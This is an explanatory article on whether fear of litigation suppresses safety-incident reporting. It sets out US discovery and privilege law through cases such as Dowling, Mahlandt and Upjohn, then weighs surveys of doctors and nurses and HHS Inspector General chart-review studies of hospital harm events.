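# Fear of Lawsuits as a Deterrent to Reporting Safety Incidents

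## What an incident report is and how it can be used against its author

An incident report is a record of a harmful or potentially harmful event, sent to the author's own organisation or to a regulator. A nurse who gives the wrong drug may file one, and so may a ship's officer who finds oil on the deck or a manufacturer whose product has hurt a customer. Reports are meant to help managers and regulators fix a hazard before it hurts anyone else. California now requires the companies that train the most capable AI models to report certain events to the state.

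People usually report far fewer events than they should, and the difference is called the reporting gap. A common explanation is fear that a lawyer, a regulator or a journalist will one day use the report against its author. US law gives that fear a solid basis. But people also leave events unreported because they did not recognise them or had no time to write them up, and an outsider cannot tell which reason explains a missing report.

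### Reports, disclosures and near misses

Much of the research and vocabulary comes from medicine. PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), uses "incident reporting" as the general name for voluntary systems that rely on the people involved in an event to describe it (*Reporting Patient Safety Events*, 2019). Through such a system, a hospital learns only what its staff choose to report. In chart review, by contrast, a reviewer searches patients' records for harm.

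Disclosure, which means telling the patient, customer or other victim what went wrong, is separate from filing an incident report. A surgeon can do either without the other. An incident report goes to a manager or a database, and the patient may never hear of it, whereas disclosure tells a potential plaintiff that there may be something to sue over. Doctors have avoided these conversations partly for fear of a malpractice suit and partly out of embarrassment, according to PSNet's *Disclosure of Errors* (2019), and a court may admit what the doctor said as evidence. A 2008 survey found that only eight states explicitly kept admissions of fault out of evidence, although most states excluded expressions of sympathy. Surveys in which doctors name lawsuits as their reason for not telling patients about errors are therefore evidence about disclosure, and the same doctors may still file incident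 reports.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) gives the example of a nurse who hands a man's pills to the other patient in a shared room. The second patient notices that they are not his and gives them back. Nobody can sue over that event because nobody suffered a loss, though a report of it might surface later if the same mistake hurts someone else. A study that pools near misses with injuries therefore mixes events that carry very different legal risks. According to ECRI's *Prevalence of Adverse Events*, the US government's standard reporting formats define an "incident" as an event that reached the patient, whether or not it caused harm, so the nurse's mistake would not count as one. Here the word also covers near misses.

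### One report in a lawsuit

Suppose a technician at an elevator company writes in a report that an elevator's doors closed on a passenger's arm and that the sensor probably failed. Six months later, the doors on another elevator of the same model break a woman's wrist, and she sues the company.

Her lawyers will ask for every report about door sensors. They can do this in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents and testimony. The federal rule, *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, covers any non-privileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if it would not be admissible at trial. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc* (1992), a first mate who had slipped on oil and hurt his back blamed a leaking mooring fitting and asked for the minutes of the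 ship's safety committee. The cruise line produced heavily redacted excerpts from four meetings, withheld the rest and won at trial. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave him a new trial and told the company to produce the minutes. The judges wrote that such papers could show whether the company knew of the hazard, whether it thought the hazard dangerous, and what it did about it.

Next the woman's lawyers offer the technician's report as an admission. Courts normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. But under the Federal Rules of Evidence, an employee's statement about his job, made while he held it, is not hearsay when offered against his employer. The court can therefore admit "The sensor probably failed" as the company's own statement.

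An incident report can be admitted as evidence even if the technician who wrote it was guessing. The leading illustration is the Eighth Circuit's *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center, Inc.* (1978). Kenneth Poos, an employee of a wolf research centre, kept a wolf named Sophie at his home. While he was out, a neighbour heard screams and saw the wolf straddling a small boy. Poos, who had seen none of this, came home, talked to the people there and left a note on the door of the centre's president: "Sophie bit a child that came in our back yard." At trial, an expert on wolves testified that the wounds were not bites, and even the boy's father thought they did not look like animal bites. The trial judge excluded the note, and the jury found for the defence. The appeals court ordered a new trial, holding that the note was admissible against both Poos and the centre, although he had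 no first-hand knowledge and had written it only for his boss. The precedent is a concern for anyone who has to file a report within the hour, before the facts are clear.

Even a mistaken report can prove notice, meaning that the company knew of a danger. Whether or not the first sensor really failed, someone had warned the company that it might have. In a case against C. R. Bard, which made a filter that doctors implant in a vein to catch blood clots, Judge David Campbell let a verdict for the patient stand. According to MassDevice's *No new trial for Bard in 4m vena cava filter loss*, he cited ten reports of filters moving out of place, all of which reached Bard less than two months after the launch, and internal analyses in which the failure rate was probably higher than the ten reports indicated. Telling its own staff to write less does not stop a company from receiving such reports.

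Notice also matters when the jury sets damages. Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss, while punitive damages punish the defendant, and in product cases a plaintiff who wants punitive damages must prove malice or something close to it. Internal safety records are often the best proof available. The judges in *Dowling* thought that shielding manufacturers' safety reviews would create a nearly insurmountable barrier for such plaintiffs. In the Bard case, the jury awarded $1.6 million in compensatory damages and $2 million in punitive damages for negligent failure to warn, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed both in *Booker v. C.R. Bard, Inc* (2020). Awards can be far larger. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that in February 2026 a federal judge in Miami upheld a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal 2019 crash of a car equipped with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Horvitz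 & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026) puts the punitive part at $200 million.

One rule of evidence gives the elevator company a little protection here. If the company redesigns the sensor after the accident, the woman cannot use the redesign to prove negligence or a defect. The rule covers the redesign but not the analysis that led to it. In *Rigsbee v. City and County of Honolulu* (2019), a U.S. District Court judge let the jury see most of an investigation report on a line-of-duty death and excluded only the four pages of recommendations.

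### Other exposures, and who bears them

A company that reports a problem to one authority may be investigated by another. In 1976 the drug maker Upjohn found that a foreign subsidiary had paid officials to win government business. It volunteered a report to the securities regulator and sent a copy to the tax service, which "immediately began an investigation," according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), and later demanded the company's internal files. Safety regulators have similar powers. In a dispute that reached the Fifth Circuit, the federal mine-safety agency subpoenaed Kaiser, and a district judge ruled that certain documents from before the accident were not privileged. Regulators may also impose penalties or order a company to stop selling a product. Shareholders can sue as well, typically when the share price falls and internal reports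 contradict what executives had told investors. Bad publicity can hurt a company even without a lawsuit. The judges in *Dowling* observed that a company with a reputation for unsafe premises loses customers and desirable employees.

Most of these costs fall on the company. The injured passenger may name the technician as a defendant, but the company is liable for his carelessness on the job and has the money to pay. Medicine is partly an exception, since patients often sue doctors by name. Employees more often stand to lose a promotion, a job or a professional licence, and PSNet calls hospital staff's worries about their performance records legitimate. Some evidence can also count against the employer but not the employee. In the wolf case, Poos's note counted against both him and his employer, but the minutes of a board meeting he had not attended could count only against the employer.

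Because of this difference, a law that keeps reports out of lawsuits may reassure the company's lawyers but do nothing for a nurse whose supervisor reads the report.

### What privilege protects

Privilege is a legal rule that keeps certain communications out of discovery or court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In the Upjohn case, the company's lawyers had sent questionnaires to its foreign managers and interviewed employees, and the Internal Revenue Service wanted the answers. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to give it access and extended the privilege to employees well below senior management, because they often have the information a lawyer needs. The privilege belongs to the company, though, which can give it up without asking the employee who spoke.

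The privilege also covers only the communication, not the underlying facts. The tax service could still ask the same employees what had happened, and it had already interviewed about 25 of them. Litigants sometimes read this limit too broadly. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn’s Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff who cited the court's distinction between facts and communications to get a county lawyer's investigation notes. She could ask witnesses about the facts, but she was not entitled to the lawyer's record of them.

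An ordinary incident report is rarely privileged, because staff write it to record an event, not to obtain legal advice. Copying in a lawyer does not make it privileged. In *Jewell v. Polar Tankers Inc*, a 2010 injury case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the magistrate judge read the company's incident investigation report and found that it was not privileged. The judge gave the company ten days to produce its root-cause documents and the person who knew most about them.

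A second protection, the work-product doctrine, covers documents that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation. The other side can still get them by showing substantial need and no other reasonable way to obtain the equivalent, but even then the court must protect the lawyer's mental impressions and opinions. The Supreme Court created the doctrine in 1947 because it worried that, without protection for lawyers' files, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten." A form that staff complete after every event, whether or not anyone is likely to sue, is hard to describe as preparation for a lawsuit.

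Hospitals have a stronger protection called medical peer-review privilege, which covers the meetings and papers in which doctors assess each other's care. The theory is that doctors would not criticise colleagues candidly if a plaintiff could read the result. Most states had put this privilege into statute by 1995, according to an article in the Environmental Law Reporter that year. A federal law whose regulations took effect in 2009 added confidentiality and privilege for safety information that providers develop with a Patient Safety Organization, an outside body that collects and analyses reports. Some AI laws now include their own protections.

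Companies outside medicine have asked for an equivalent, the "self-critical analysis" privilege, with mixed results. Some district courts have protected the opinions and recommendations in accident investigations but not the factual data, according to Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* The judge in *Jewell* found no basis for the privilege. The law firm HFW warns clients that a root-cause report can be a "roadmap" for an injured person's lawyer and that its protection depends on the circumstances, while measurements, photographs and witness statements are not protected. The Supreme Court said in *Upjohn* that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all," and an author who cannot predict the outcome will probably write as if there were no protection.

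The Ninth Circuit judges in *Dowling* thought that companies would "rarely, if ever" cut back routine safety reviews for fear of discovery, since avoiding lawsuits is a main reason to hold them. They pointed out that car makers kept doing the reviews after an internal cost memorandum had exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. They were less confident about investigations of accidents that had already happened, where a lawsuit is a real prospect and people are more likely to hold back. The distinction is sensible, and most incident reports about injuries fall into the second group. But whether fear of lawsuits stops people from writing things down is an empirical question, and the judges reasoned from incentives without measuring the effect.

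### Four reasons for silence

An incident may go unreported because the observer doesn't recognise it as reportable, doesn't know how to report it, finds that reporting takes too much time or money, or is afraid. A federal inspector general found that hospital staff failed to report 86% of events, which ECRI's *Event Reporting* attributes partly to mistaken ideas of what counts as harm. Doctors in particular tend to be unsure what to report and how, and may think that reporting is somebody else's job. Staff may also suspect that the effort is wasted, and doctors and others commonly complain that they file a report and hear nothing back.

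A person can fear a lawsuit, discipline (a reprimand, dismissal, the loss of a licence or of the right to practise at a hospital) or a damaged reputation. AHRQ's summary of a 2004 article by Kathleen Mazor, Steven Simon and Jerry Gurwitz mentions all of these as things doctors may expect if they tell a patient about an error. The same distinction applies to incident reports, and each fear needs a different remedy. Keeping reports out of court addresses the fear of lawsuits but doesn't protect the person from a vindictive manager or a hostile newspaper.

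A large gap doesn't show which of these causes is responsible, since each results in a missing report. Part of the gap may also come from disagreement about what counts as an adverse event. Researchers usually count events by having trained reviewers read patients' charts, and according to PSNet, reviewers usually agree only moderately on whether an adverse event occurred. A nurse who filed no report may have judged, as some reviewers would, that there was no adverse event.

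In *What is Near-Miss Reporting?*, Brigitta Mueller looked at more than five million events reported to a Patient Safety Organization. Two thirds had reached the patient and only 15% were near misses. Yet near misses are 7 to 100 times as common as harm, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004). Even at the low end of that range, an event that reached a patient was roughly thirty times as likely to be reported as a near miss. This estimate is rough because the two sources do not define events identically, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size. Near misses leave no injured person to bring a claim, and federal law gives special protection to the system in which these events were reported. Fear of discipline could still explain some of the underreporting, and so could the belief that a mistake caught in time is not worth a form. Fear of lawsuits should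 instead cause the most underreporting among the worst injuries. But staff are also least likely to overlook those events, so a high reporting rate for them would not by itself show that nobody was afraid.

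## Surveys of doctors and nurses

Researchers have asked tens of thousands of hospital staff why people leave incidents unreported. Fear of some kind usually ranks at or near the top of the answers. But lawsuits are only one of the things doctors and nurses fear, and in several surveys a large share of them did not know how to file a report or what belonged in one.

### Telling patients about errors

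The best-known survey is about disclosing errors to patients, not filing incident reports. In *US and Canadian physicians' attitudes and experiences regarding disclosing errors to patients*, Gallagher, Waterman and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 physicians in Canada and two US states, Missouri and Washington, with a response rate of 62.9%. Of these, 98% supported telling patients about serious errors, though 74% thought that doing so would be very difficult. The doctors' estimates of the probability of a lawsuit were unrelated to their support for disclosure, whereas those who thought a suit likely should have been less supportive if the prospect deterred them.

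Support for disclosure did vary with how doctors thought it would affect the risk of being sued. Two thirds agreed that disclosing a serious error reduces that risk, and doctors who believed that patients sue less after disclosure had 1.58 times the odds of supporting it more strongly. The two results are compatible, because a surgeon who expects lawsuits whatever she does gains nothing by keeping quiet. If she cared only about her own legal position, her decision would depend on whether talking to the patient raises or lowers the risk. So the survey doesn't show that doctors ignore the law when they decide what to tell patients. The association could also arise because doctors who favour honesty on principle persuade themselves that it is legally safe.

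Canadian and US doctors work in different malpractice environments, yet their attitudes toward disclosing errors were similar overall. Thomas Gallagher, who led the research, suggested that the culture of medicine may be a bigger obstacle than the malpractice environment, according to *Physicians still resist full disclosure of errors*. But Canadians had 43% higher odds of stronger support for disclosure after the researchers accounted for other factors, a difference about as large as the one between doctors outside private practice and those in it. In a companion paper, *Choosing your words carefully* (2006), Gallagher's team asked doctors what they would say to a patient after a hypothetical error, and Canadians also disclosed more. A single survey of doctors in Canada, Missouri and Washington cannot separate the effect of the law from that of training or the way each country pays for health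 care.

The companion paper also shows that doctors' general attitudes toward disclosure can differ greatly from what they plan to tell a patient. When the error was more apparent, 51% of the doctors explicitly mentioned it, compared with 32% when it was less apparent. Hiding an obvious error offers little protection, so doctors worried about a lawsuit might well mention obvious errors more often, but so might doctors who were embarrassed. Surgeons were somewhat more supportive of disclosure in principle than other doctors, but only 19% of surgical specialists mentioned the error, compared with 58% of medical specialists, although the two groups may not have had comparable cases.

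Lauris Kaldjian, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Iowa, argued in *Malpractice fear only one barrier to disclosing errors* (2006) that even without malpractice suits, embarrassment and distress would leave doctors facing "an enormous hurdle," because they had set out to help someone and had hurt them instead. His team had reviewed more than 300 papers, held focus groups, and identified 118 factors that help or hinder disclosure. They sorted the obstacles into four groups, one of which included both malpractice suits and loss of status. These findings reflect what doctors talk about, though, and Kaldjian's claim about a world without lawsuits is his judgement.

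### Filing a report

*Lost opportunities* (Garbutt, Waterman and colleagues, 2008) used the US part of Gallagher's survey to study reports to the hospital, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Of the 1,082 respondents, all of whom treated hospital patients, 92% agreed that they should report serious errors and 73% said the same of near misses. Asked what would make them more willing to report formally, 88% wanted the information to be "confidential and nondiscoverable," 85% wanted evidence that someone would use it to improve the system, 84% wanted a non-punitive system and 66% wanted a process that took less than two minutes.

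The 88% is probably the best single figure in these surveys to support the view that lawsuits suppress reports, but it is weaker than it looks. The option combined two requests, and a doctor who wanted to keep a report from his head of department would have ticked it without thinking about legal discovery. Respondents could also tick as many features as they liked, so they could ask for protection without giving up any other feature. The next two most popular answers were within four percentage points of it.

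Some of the doctors may have feared a risk that the law had already reduced. Garbutt and colleagues note that quality-assurance statutes generally protect what doctors tell a hospital's reporting system, and recommend that hospitals tell doctors this. Many doctors knew little about these systems, and 45% could not say whether their hospital had one designed to improve safety. Doctors were more likely to discuss an error with colleagues than to report it to the hospital's risk managers or its patient-safety programme. They may have preferred conversation because it leaves no document for a lawyer to demand, or because it is quicker than filling in a form.

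*Reporting Medical Errors to Improve Patient Safety* (Kaldjian, Jones, Wu and colleagues, 2008), the next large US survey, found that ignorance about reporting was just as common. Of the 338 doctors at teaching hospitals who responded (a response rate of 74%), only 54.8% knew how to report an error, and only 39.5% knew what kind of error to report. Doctors who knew how to report were more willing to do so in hypothetical cases, as were those who believed that reporting improves care.

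The survey also suggests that doctors fail to report errors much more often than their answers to hypothetical questions imply. When Kaldjian and colleagues described an error that caused major harm, 92% of the doctors said they would probably report it. Only 3.8% had ever reported a real one, but most of the doctors may never have made such an error. It is fairer to compare the doctors who had reported an error with those who admitted to leaving one unreported. For major errors, each group made up 3.8% of the doctors, or about 13 people. For minor errors, 17.8% had reported one and 16.9% admitted to not reporting one. Some doctors may belong to both groups, and others may have left errors unreported without admitting it.

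*Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (Weissman, Annas and colleagues, 2005) surveyed hospital chief executives and chief operating officers in six states in 2002 and 2003, and received answers from 203 of 320 hospitals. Of those who answered, 79% thought that a mandatory, non-confidential reporting system would encourage lawsuits, and 69% thought that it would discourage staff from reporting to the hospital's own system. The 69% figure is weak evidence of what a nurse would do, because the executives were predicting other people's behavior and their own hospitals would have faced the claims and the publicity.

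Executives objected a little less to public reporting in the two states whose laws already let the public see some of the information, which HealthDay identifies as Massachusetts and Colorado. There, 22% were willing to release the hospital's name, compared with 4% to 6% elsewhere. Weissman and colleagues also described hypothetical injuries to the executives. More than 90% said their hospital would report a serious injury to the state, but far fewer said it would report a moderate or minor one, even when they would tell the patient or family. Fear of lawsuits does not explain this well, since the patient is the most likely to sue. The executives may have feared the regulator or the newspapers, or may have seen little point in reporting small injuries to the state.

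### Why the rankings conflict

Two reviews ranked fear of consequences first among the reasons for not reporting. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 110 studies with more than 29,000 participants and counted every mention of a barrier. Fear accounted for 161 of the 748 mentions, ahead of problems with the reporting process at 110. But the fear category ranges from guilt to losing one's job, and only 30 of the mentions were about litigation. If the individual reasons are ranked instead of the categories, litigation comes seventh.

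| Reason for not reporting, from Archer and colleagues | Mentions | Share of all 748 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little value placed on reporting, often because nothing improves | 53 | 7.1% |
| Fear of consequences in general | 51 | 6.8% |
| Workload and other priorities | 50 | 6.7% |
| Little or no harm to the patient | 40 | 5.3% |
| Unclear how reporting works | 36 | 4.8% |
| Unclear what counts as an adverse event or near miss | 31 | 4.1% |
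| Fear of litigation | 30 | 4.0% |
| Time needed to complete a report | 29 | 3.9% |

Some of the 51 general mentions may include lawsuits. Even if all of them did, litigation would account for about 11% of all mentions. These percentages are shares of the mentions in studies, not of unreported incidents. A study that mentioned the same barrier twice counted twice, and Archer and colleagues acknowledge that a barrier may score highly because researchers have studied it more.

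*Common Barriers to Reporting Medical Errors* (Aljabari and Kadhim, 2021) found that fear was an important barrier in 19 of 30 studies. Blame was by far the most common fear, and the others included legal consequences, dismissal, punishment and the loss of colleagues' respect. Going by its summary of each study, fear was important in 3 of the 8 from the United States and 16 of the 22 from elsewhere. If lawsuits were the main worry, one would expect the American share to be higher, given the country's reputation for malpractice suits. However, eight studies is a small sample, and 26 of the 30 included nurses, who probably have more to fear from a manager than from a plaintiff.

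The ranking of barriers also depends on how the question is asked. *Perceived Barriers of Incident Reporting Among Internists* (2021) asked 115 doctors at a large medical centre in Qatar to choose the single most important barrier. 36% chose not knowing that the reporting system existed, and 26% chose not being able to access or use it. Fear of retaliation and the belief that a report would change nothing got 13% each. In their free-text answers, though, the same doctors stressed fear of blame, lack of anonymity and poor training. Allowing only one choice hides any reason that usually comes second. It also doesn't show whether the doctors would report incidents once they knew about the system. 46% said that they would not report an incident in which they had been involved, and 63% would not report one that involved a colleague or friend. A doctor worried mainly about being sued should be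 more reluctant to report her own mistakes than a colleague's, so the higher figure for colleagues and friends looks more like loyalty, or fear of a quarrel.

Training may therefore reveal a fear of reporting that lack of knowledge had hidden. The 308 Jordanian nurses in *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses* (2023) knew a good deal about incident reporting, and their main barriers to reporting were worry about discipline, fear of blame and forgetting. The comparison with Qatar is loose because the studies covered different professions and used different questions.

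When respondents rate each barrier separately, the ratings can differ very little. In *Attitudes toward patients’ safety among healthcare professionals in the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a survey that covered eight barriers, the number of respondents who answered "often" ranged only from 103 to 129 per barrier. Time had the highest count (129), while fear of retribution (109) and uncertainty about how to submit a report (103) were nearly equal. None of the eight items was about lawsuits.

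In *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* (2024), Anderson, Stephens and colleagues gave general surgeons and urologists at a Kentucky hospital fourteen possible reasons for not reporting, with litigation and departmental discipline as separate items. The text gives no percentage for either. The leading reasons were a lack of feedback, confusion about what to report and fear of reporting people in authority, and 67% of respondents felt that a report writes up the person instead of the problem. Only 39 of the 116 doctors invited took part, so a few different answers could have changed the order of the reasons.

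Other recent studies are just as divided. *Medical Error Reporting among healthcare workers in a Kenyan tertiary level hospital* (2025) found that fear of victimisation (24.7%) ranked well ahead of lack of awareness (10.3%). In focus groups at an English mental-health trust, 52 staff called time the biggest barrier (*How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, 2025). *Breaking the Silence* (2025) examined disclosure among Saudi nurses, who rated fear of losing the patient's trust as the highest psychological barrier.

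### Fear before and after a mistake

In *Perspectives of Emergency Clinicians About Medical Errors Resulting in Patient Harm*, Ostrovsky, Novack and colleagues (2022) asked emergency doctors and other senior clinicians in Massachusetts whether, in daily practice, they feared making a mistake that would harm a patient, and whether they feared making one that would lead to a lawsuit. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), fear of harm averaged 4.40 and fear of a lawsuit averaged 3.40, just below the midpoint. The article reports 1,222 respondents, but its breakdowns by sex and by profession both add up to 1,122.

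The result counts against the idea that lawsuits dominate doctors' thinking. It is less informative about incident reporting, because clinicians decide whether to report after the mistake, when the patient has already been harmed or escaped harm but any lawsuit is still to come. Clinicians who worried more about patients also tended to worry more about lawsuits (a correlation of 0.53). More experienced clinicians feared lawsuits less, perhaps because few of them had seen the suits they once expected, or because the most anxious had left.

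For *Conditions that influence the impact of malpractice litigation risk on physicians' behavior*, Renkema, Broekhuis and Ahaus (2014) interviewed 22 people in the Netherlands who dealt with malpractice cases, including doctors, hospital managers, lawyers and insurers. The interviews pointed to four conditions that might strengthen or weaken the effect of legal risk on reporting and disclosure: how complex the care was, whether doctors talked about incidents with colleagues, whether responsibility fell on one person, and how the hospital treated the doctor afterwards. Safety staff at one hospital said the hospital protected doctors who reported a calamity themselves, showed regret and cooperated, unless they had been reckless. Only five of the 22 were interviewed as physicians, and the researchers relied on earlier studies for the premise that legal risk affects behaviour, so the interviews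 cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect.

At that hospital, a doctor who feared a lawsuit had a reason to report. Other researchers have found the same reaction. In the studies that Archer and colleagues reviewed, fear of litigation appeared 30 times as a barrier to reporting, 8 times as something that encouraged it, and 4 times as something that made no difference. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may report an incident to get her own account on file first, or to get the hospital's lawyers on her side early. Surveys that offer fear of lawsuits only as a reason for not reporting miss this effect.

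### From a stated reason to a missing report

Surveys are good evidence of what staff believe and what comes to mind when they are asked. Those beliefs matter even when they are wrong, because a nurse who thinks a lawyer will read her report may keep quiet even if the law protects it. But none of these surveys measures how many reports fear prevented, because they count people rather than incidents. If 30% of the doctors in a hospital cited lawsuits, each of them might have withheld one report in a career or one a month.

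Reasons for not reporting also overlap. A resident may be busy, unsure whether the event counts and afraid of his supervisor, and he may still not report if the legislature protects incident reports from legal discovery. Respondents may also prefer to give reasons that sound respectable, which could bias the results in either direction. Some may blame lawyers rather than admit that they could not be bothered, while doctors who think of themselves as conscientious may not want to admit to fear.

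Gallagher's method avoids some of this because the researchers compared each doctor's estimate of the legal risk with that doctor's support for disclosure, rather than relying on people's accounts of their own motives. Archer and colleagues suggest going further by comparing how afraid individual staff are with how many incidents they report. Even that comparison would need to account for how many incidents each person had seen.

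Questionnaires cannot fully capture incidents that staff never recognised. A nurse who thinks that a patient's fall was nobody's fault, or that a rash was part of the illness, never decides whether to report it. When surveyed, she will answer from the incidents she remembers, which are those where she knew something had gone wrong and had time to worry about it. Lists of reasons for not reporting therefore probably understate failure to recognise incidents and overstate fear.

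## Hospital records compared with the reports that were filed

Chart review can uncover many of the incidents that staff overlooked or forgot. Researchers can then ask each hospital whether it recorded the incident and, if not, why. Because this method counts incidents, it can show what share of the unreported ones each explanation accounts for.

Two national studies of this kind come from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programmes. Its *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the source of the 86% figure mentioned earlier, used a random sample of 780 patients discharged from hospital in October 2008, all on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Reviewers picked out 420 cases with a warning sign, such as a return to hospital within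 30 days. Doctors then read those patients' records and found 302 harm events. They counted any injury from medical care that needed treatment or had serious consequences, whether or not anyone had made a mistake, so a side effect of a correctly prescribed drug could count.

### What hospitals missed

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) repeated the exercise for October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients, and 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of the events. The hospitals had captured 94 of these (35%) in an incident-reporting or other surveillance system and missed 49%. The inspectors could not tell whether the hospitals had captured the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

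Staff most often explained a missed event as a known complication or side effect of treatment rather than harm. In other cases, the hospital did not normally record events of that kind. Several hospitals required a record only when the patient died or was seriously injured, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. The table shows the breakdown from TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* as the number of events per 100 that harmed a patient.

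| Reason the hospital missed the event | Share of missed events | Out of 100 harm events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff did not consider it harm | 46% | 23 |
| Hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease | 20% | 10 |
| Not standard practice to capture it | 16% | 8 |
| The hospital's systems should have captured it | 8% | 4 |
| It happened after discharge | 4% | 2 |
| None of the above | 6% | 3 |

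The last column adds up to 50 instead of 49 because of rounding. Fierce Healthcare gives 18% for events that it was not standard practice to capture, which would be about 9 in 100, but Becker's Hospital Review and TechTarget both give 16%.

### A ceiling on fear

These figures give a rough upper limit on how many events were missed because someone was afraid. Of the 49 missed events in every 100, staff saw no harm in about 23, and another 8 or 9 were of a kind the hospital did not normally record. That leaves 18 or 19 for all other reasons, including fear of lawsuits. About 10 of those were hard to tell apart from the patient's illness, and 2 happened after the patient had gone home. If the stated reasons are all accurate, fear could explain only the remaining 6 or 7. The sample contained about 130 missed events, and hospitals said they should have captured 8% of them, or roughly ten.

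The limit holds only if the reasons hospitals gave are true. They gave them in 2023 for events in October 2018, and whoever answered may never have spoken to the nurse or doctor involved. They were also writing to a federal inspector, and few hospitals would volunteer to one that their staff were afraid of being sued. For the 2012 study, HHS OIG had asked hospitals to explain each missing report, and fear was not among the reasons it listed. That could mean that fear was rare, or that administrators did not know about it or preferred not to mention it.

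Even if every answer was honest, the calculation sets a limit on how many events were missing, not on how many people kept quiet. Of the events that hospitals captured, 54% were found through reviews of medical records. A hospital would have counted such an event as captured even if a nurse had been too frightened to report it. Staff could also have concealed some of the 16 events in every 100 whose status was unclear.

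Fear of lawsuits can also make the gap look larger than it is. HHS OIG warned in 2012 that some hospitals might have withheld information about events they had captured, partly because they feared liability from releasing the documents. Staff would have reported these events, but the inspectors would not have seen the reports.

Mark Graban, a consultant who writes about hospital management, thinks the 2025 findings point to futility more than fear. In Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026), he notes that hospitals investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events for which the inspectors had enough information, and only 11 of those investigations led to any change. Staff who see so few reports lead to change may well stop filing them. But hospitals didn't give futility as a reason either, and Graban is inferring the motives of nurses and doctors from what their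 hospitals told the inspectors.

### Whether hospitals improved after 2012

HHS OIG wrote in a 2025 memo that the fall from 86% to 49% "suggests improvement." Its later overview, *Adverse Events* (2025), says only that hospitals "may have improved."

The caution is justified because the 49% excludes events whose status was unclear and the two studies counted different systems. The shares that hospitals definitely captured are a better comparison, at 14% in the first study and 35% in the second. The first study covered incident-reporting systems, including specialised ones such as infection logs, and treated reviews of medical records as a separate way of finding harm. The second also counted other surveillance systems.

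Excluding the events they found through record reviews, hospitals captured about 16% of harm events in 2018, hardly more than the 14% of a decade earlier. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure included a few events that staff had found by reading charts before they filed a report. Still, hospitals may have become better at finding harm without their staff becoming more willing to report it.

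Fear could also explain more of the unreported events in the older study. Administrators said that staff had probably not seen 62% of all harm events as reportable. Another 25% were of a type that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Administrators guessed that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report, but fear could account for some of these cases. Even if it accounted for all of them, removing it would have raised the reporting rate only from 14% to 38%.

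### Whether unclear definitions hide fear

These calculations treat "staff did not consider it harm" and "staff were afraid" as alternatives, but a critic could object that fear can affect what staff judge to be harm. A worried surgeon who nicks a patient's bowel may sincerely believe that there is nothing to report because the injury is a known risk of the operation. Her hospital would then list the event among those that staff did not consider harm, even if fear had influenced her judgement.

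A hospital can do the same thing through its policies. A short list of reportable events leaves fewer documents for a plaintiff's lawyer to demand, and a nurse who follows the list may never have reason to be afraid. If fear shaped all these judgements and policies, the most events it could account for would rise from 18 or 19 in every 100 to all 49.

Some of the evidence fits this objection. In 2018, hospitals were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures, which a particular person performs. They were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. In the 2012 study, staff reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported events included four fatal bleeds in patients on blood-thinning drugs. Staff are unlikely to overlook such outcomes, so there may be another reason they didn't report them.

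Staff may have had reasons other than fear for not reporting. They often seem to base the decision on whether anyone made a mistake rather than on how badly the patient fared. Administrators in the 2012 study said that 12% of all harm events went unreported because there was no perceptible error, and another 12% because the event was an expected outcome or side effect. A death from bleeding can look like a known hazard of the drug. Surgical complications can also seem expected, since surgeons routinely warn patients about them beforehand.

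Patient falls are harder to reconcile with the objection. A fall with an injury is conspicuous, and the family may well ask why nobody was watching. If fear determined what staff reported, falls should often have gone unreported, yet staff had reported all five in the 2012 sample. They had reported none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid, an injury that is easier to miss and harder to blame on one person. Hospitals had trained their staff to report falls, so the contrast suggests that clear instructions matter more than legal risk. However, five falls are a small sample, and staff gain little by hiding a fall that the patient already knows about. Training is also not always enough, since staff had reported only 5 of 22 pressure ulcers even though hospitals typically trained them to report those too.

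Hospitals' reasons for not investigating an event resembled their reasons for not recording one: the harm was not preventable, or it was a known complication. But the hospital had already recorded the events it chose not to investigate, so it could no longer avoid a record by calling the harm normal. This makes it more likely that staff believed the reasons they gave. However, an investigation can produce a more damaging document than the original report, and a hospital worried about lawsuits might want to avoid that as well.

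A better test would compare preventable events with unpreventable ones. Reviewers judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the harm events in 2018. If fear influences what staff count as harm, hospitals should miss a larger share of the preventable events, because those could show that somebody was at fault. If staff are instead confused about definitions, preventability should matter much less, although an obvious mistake is also easier to recognise.

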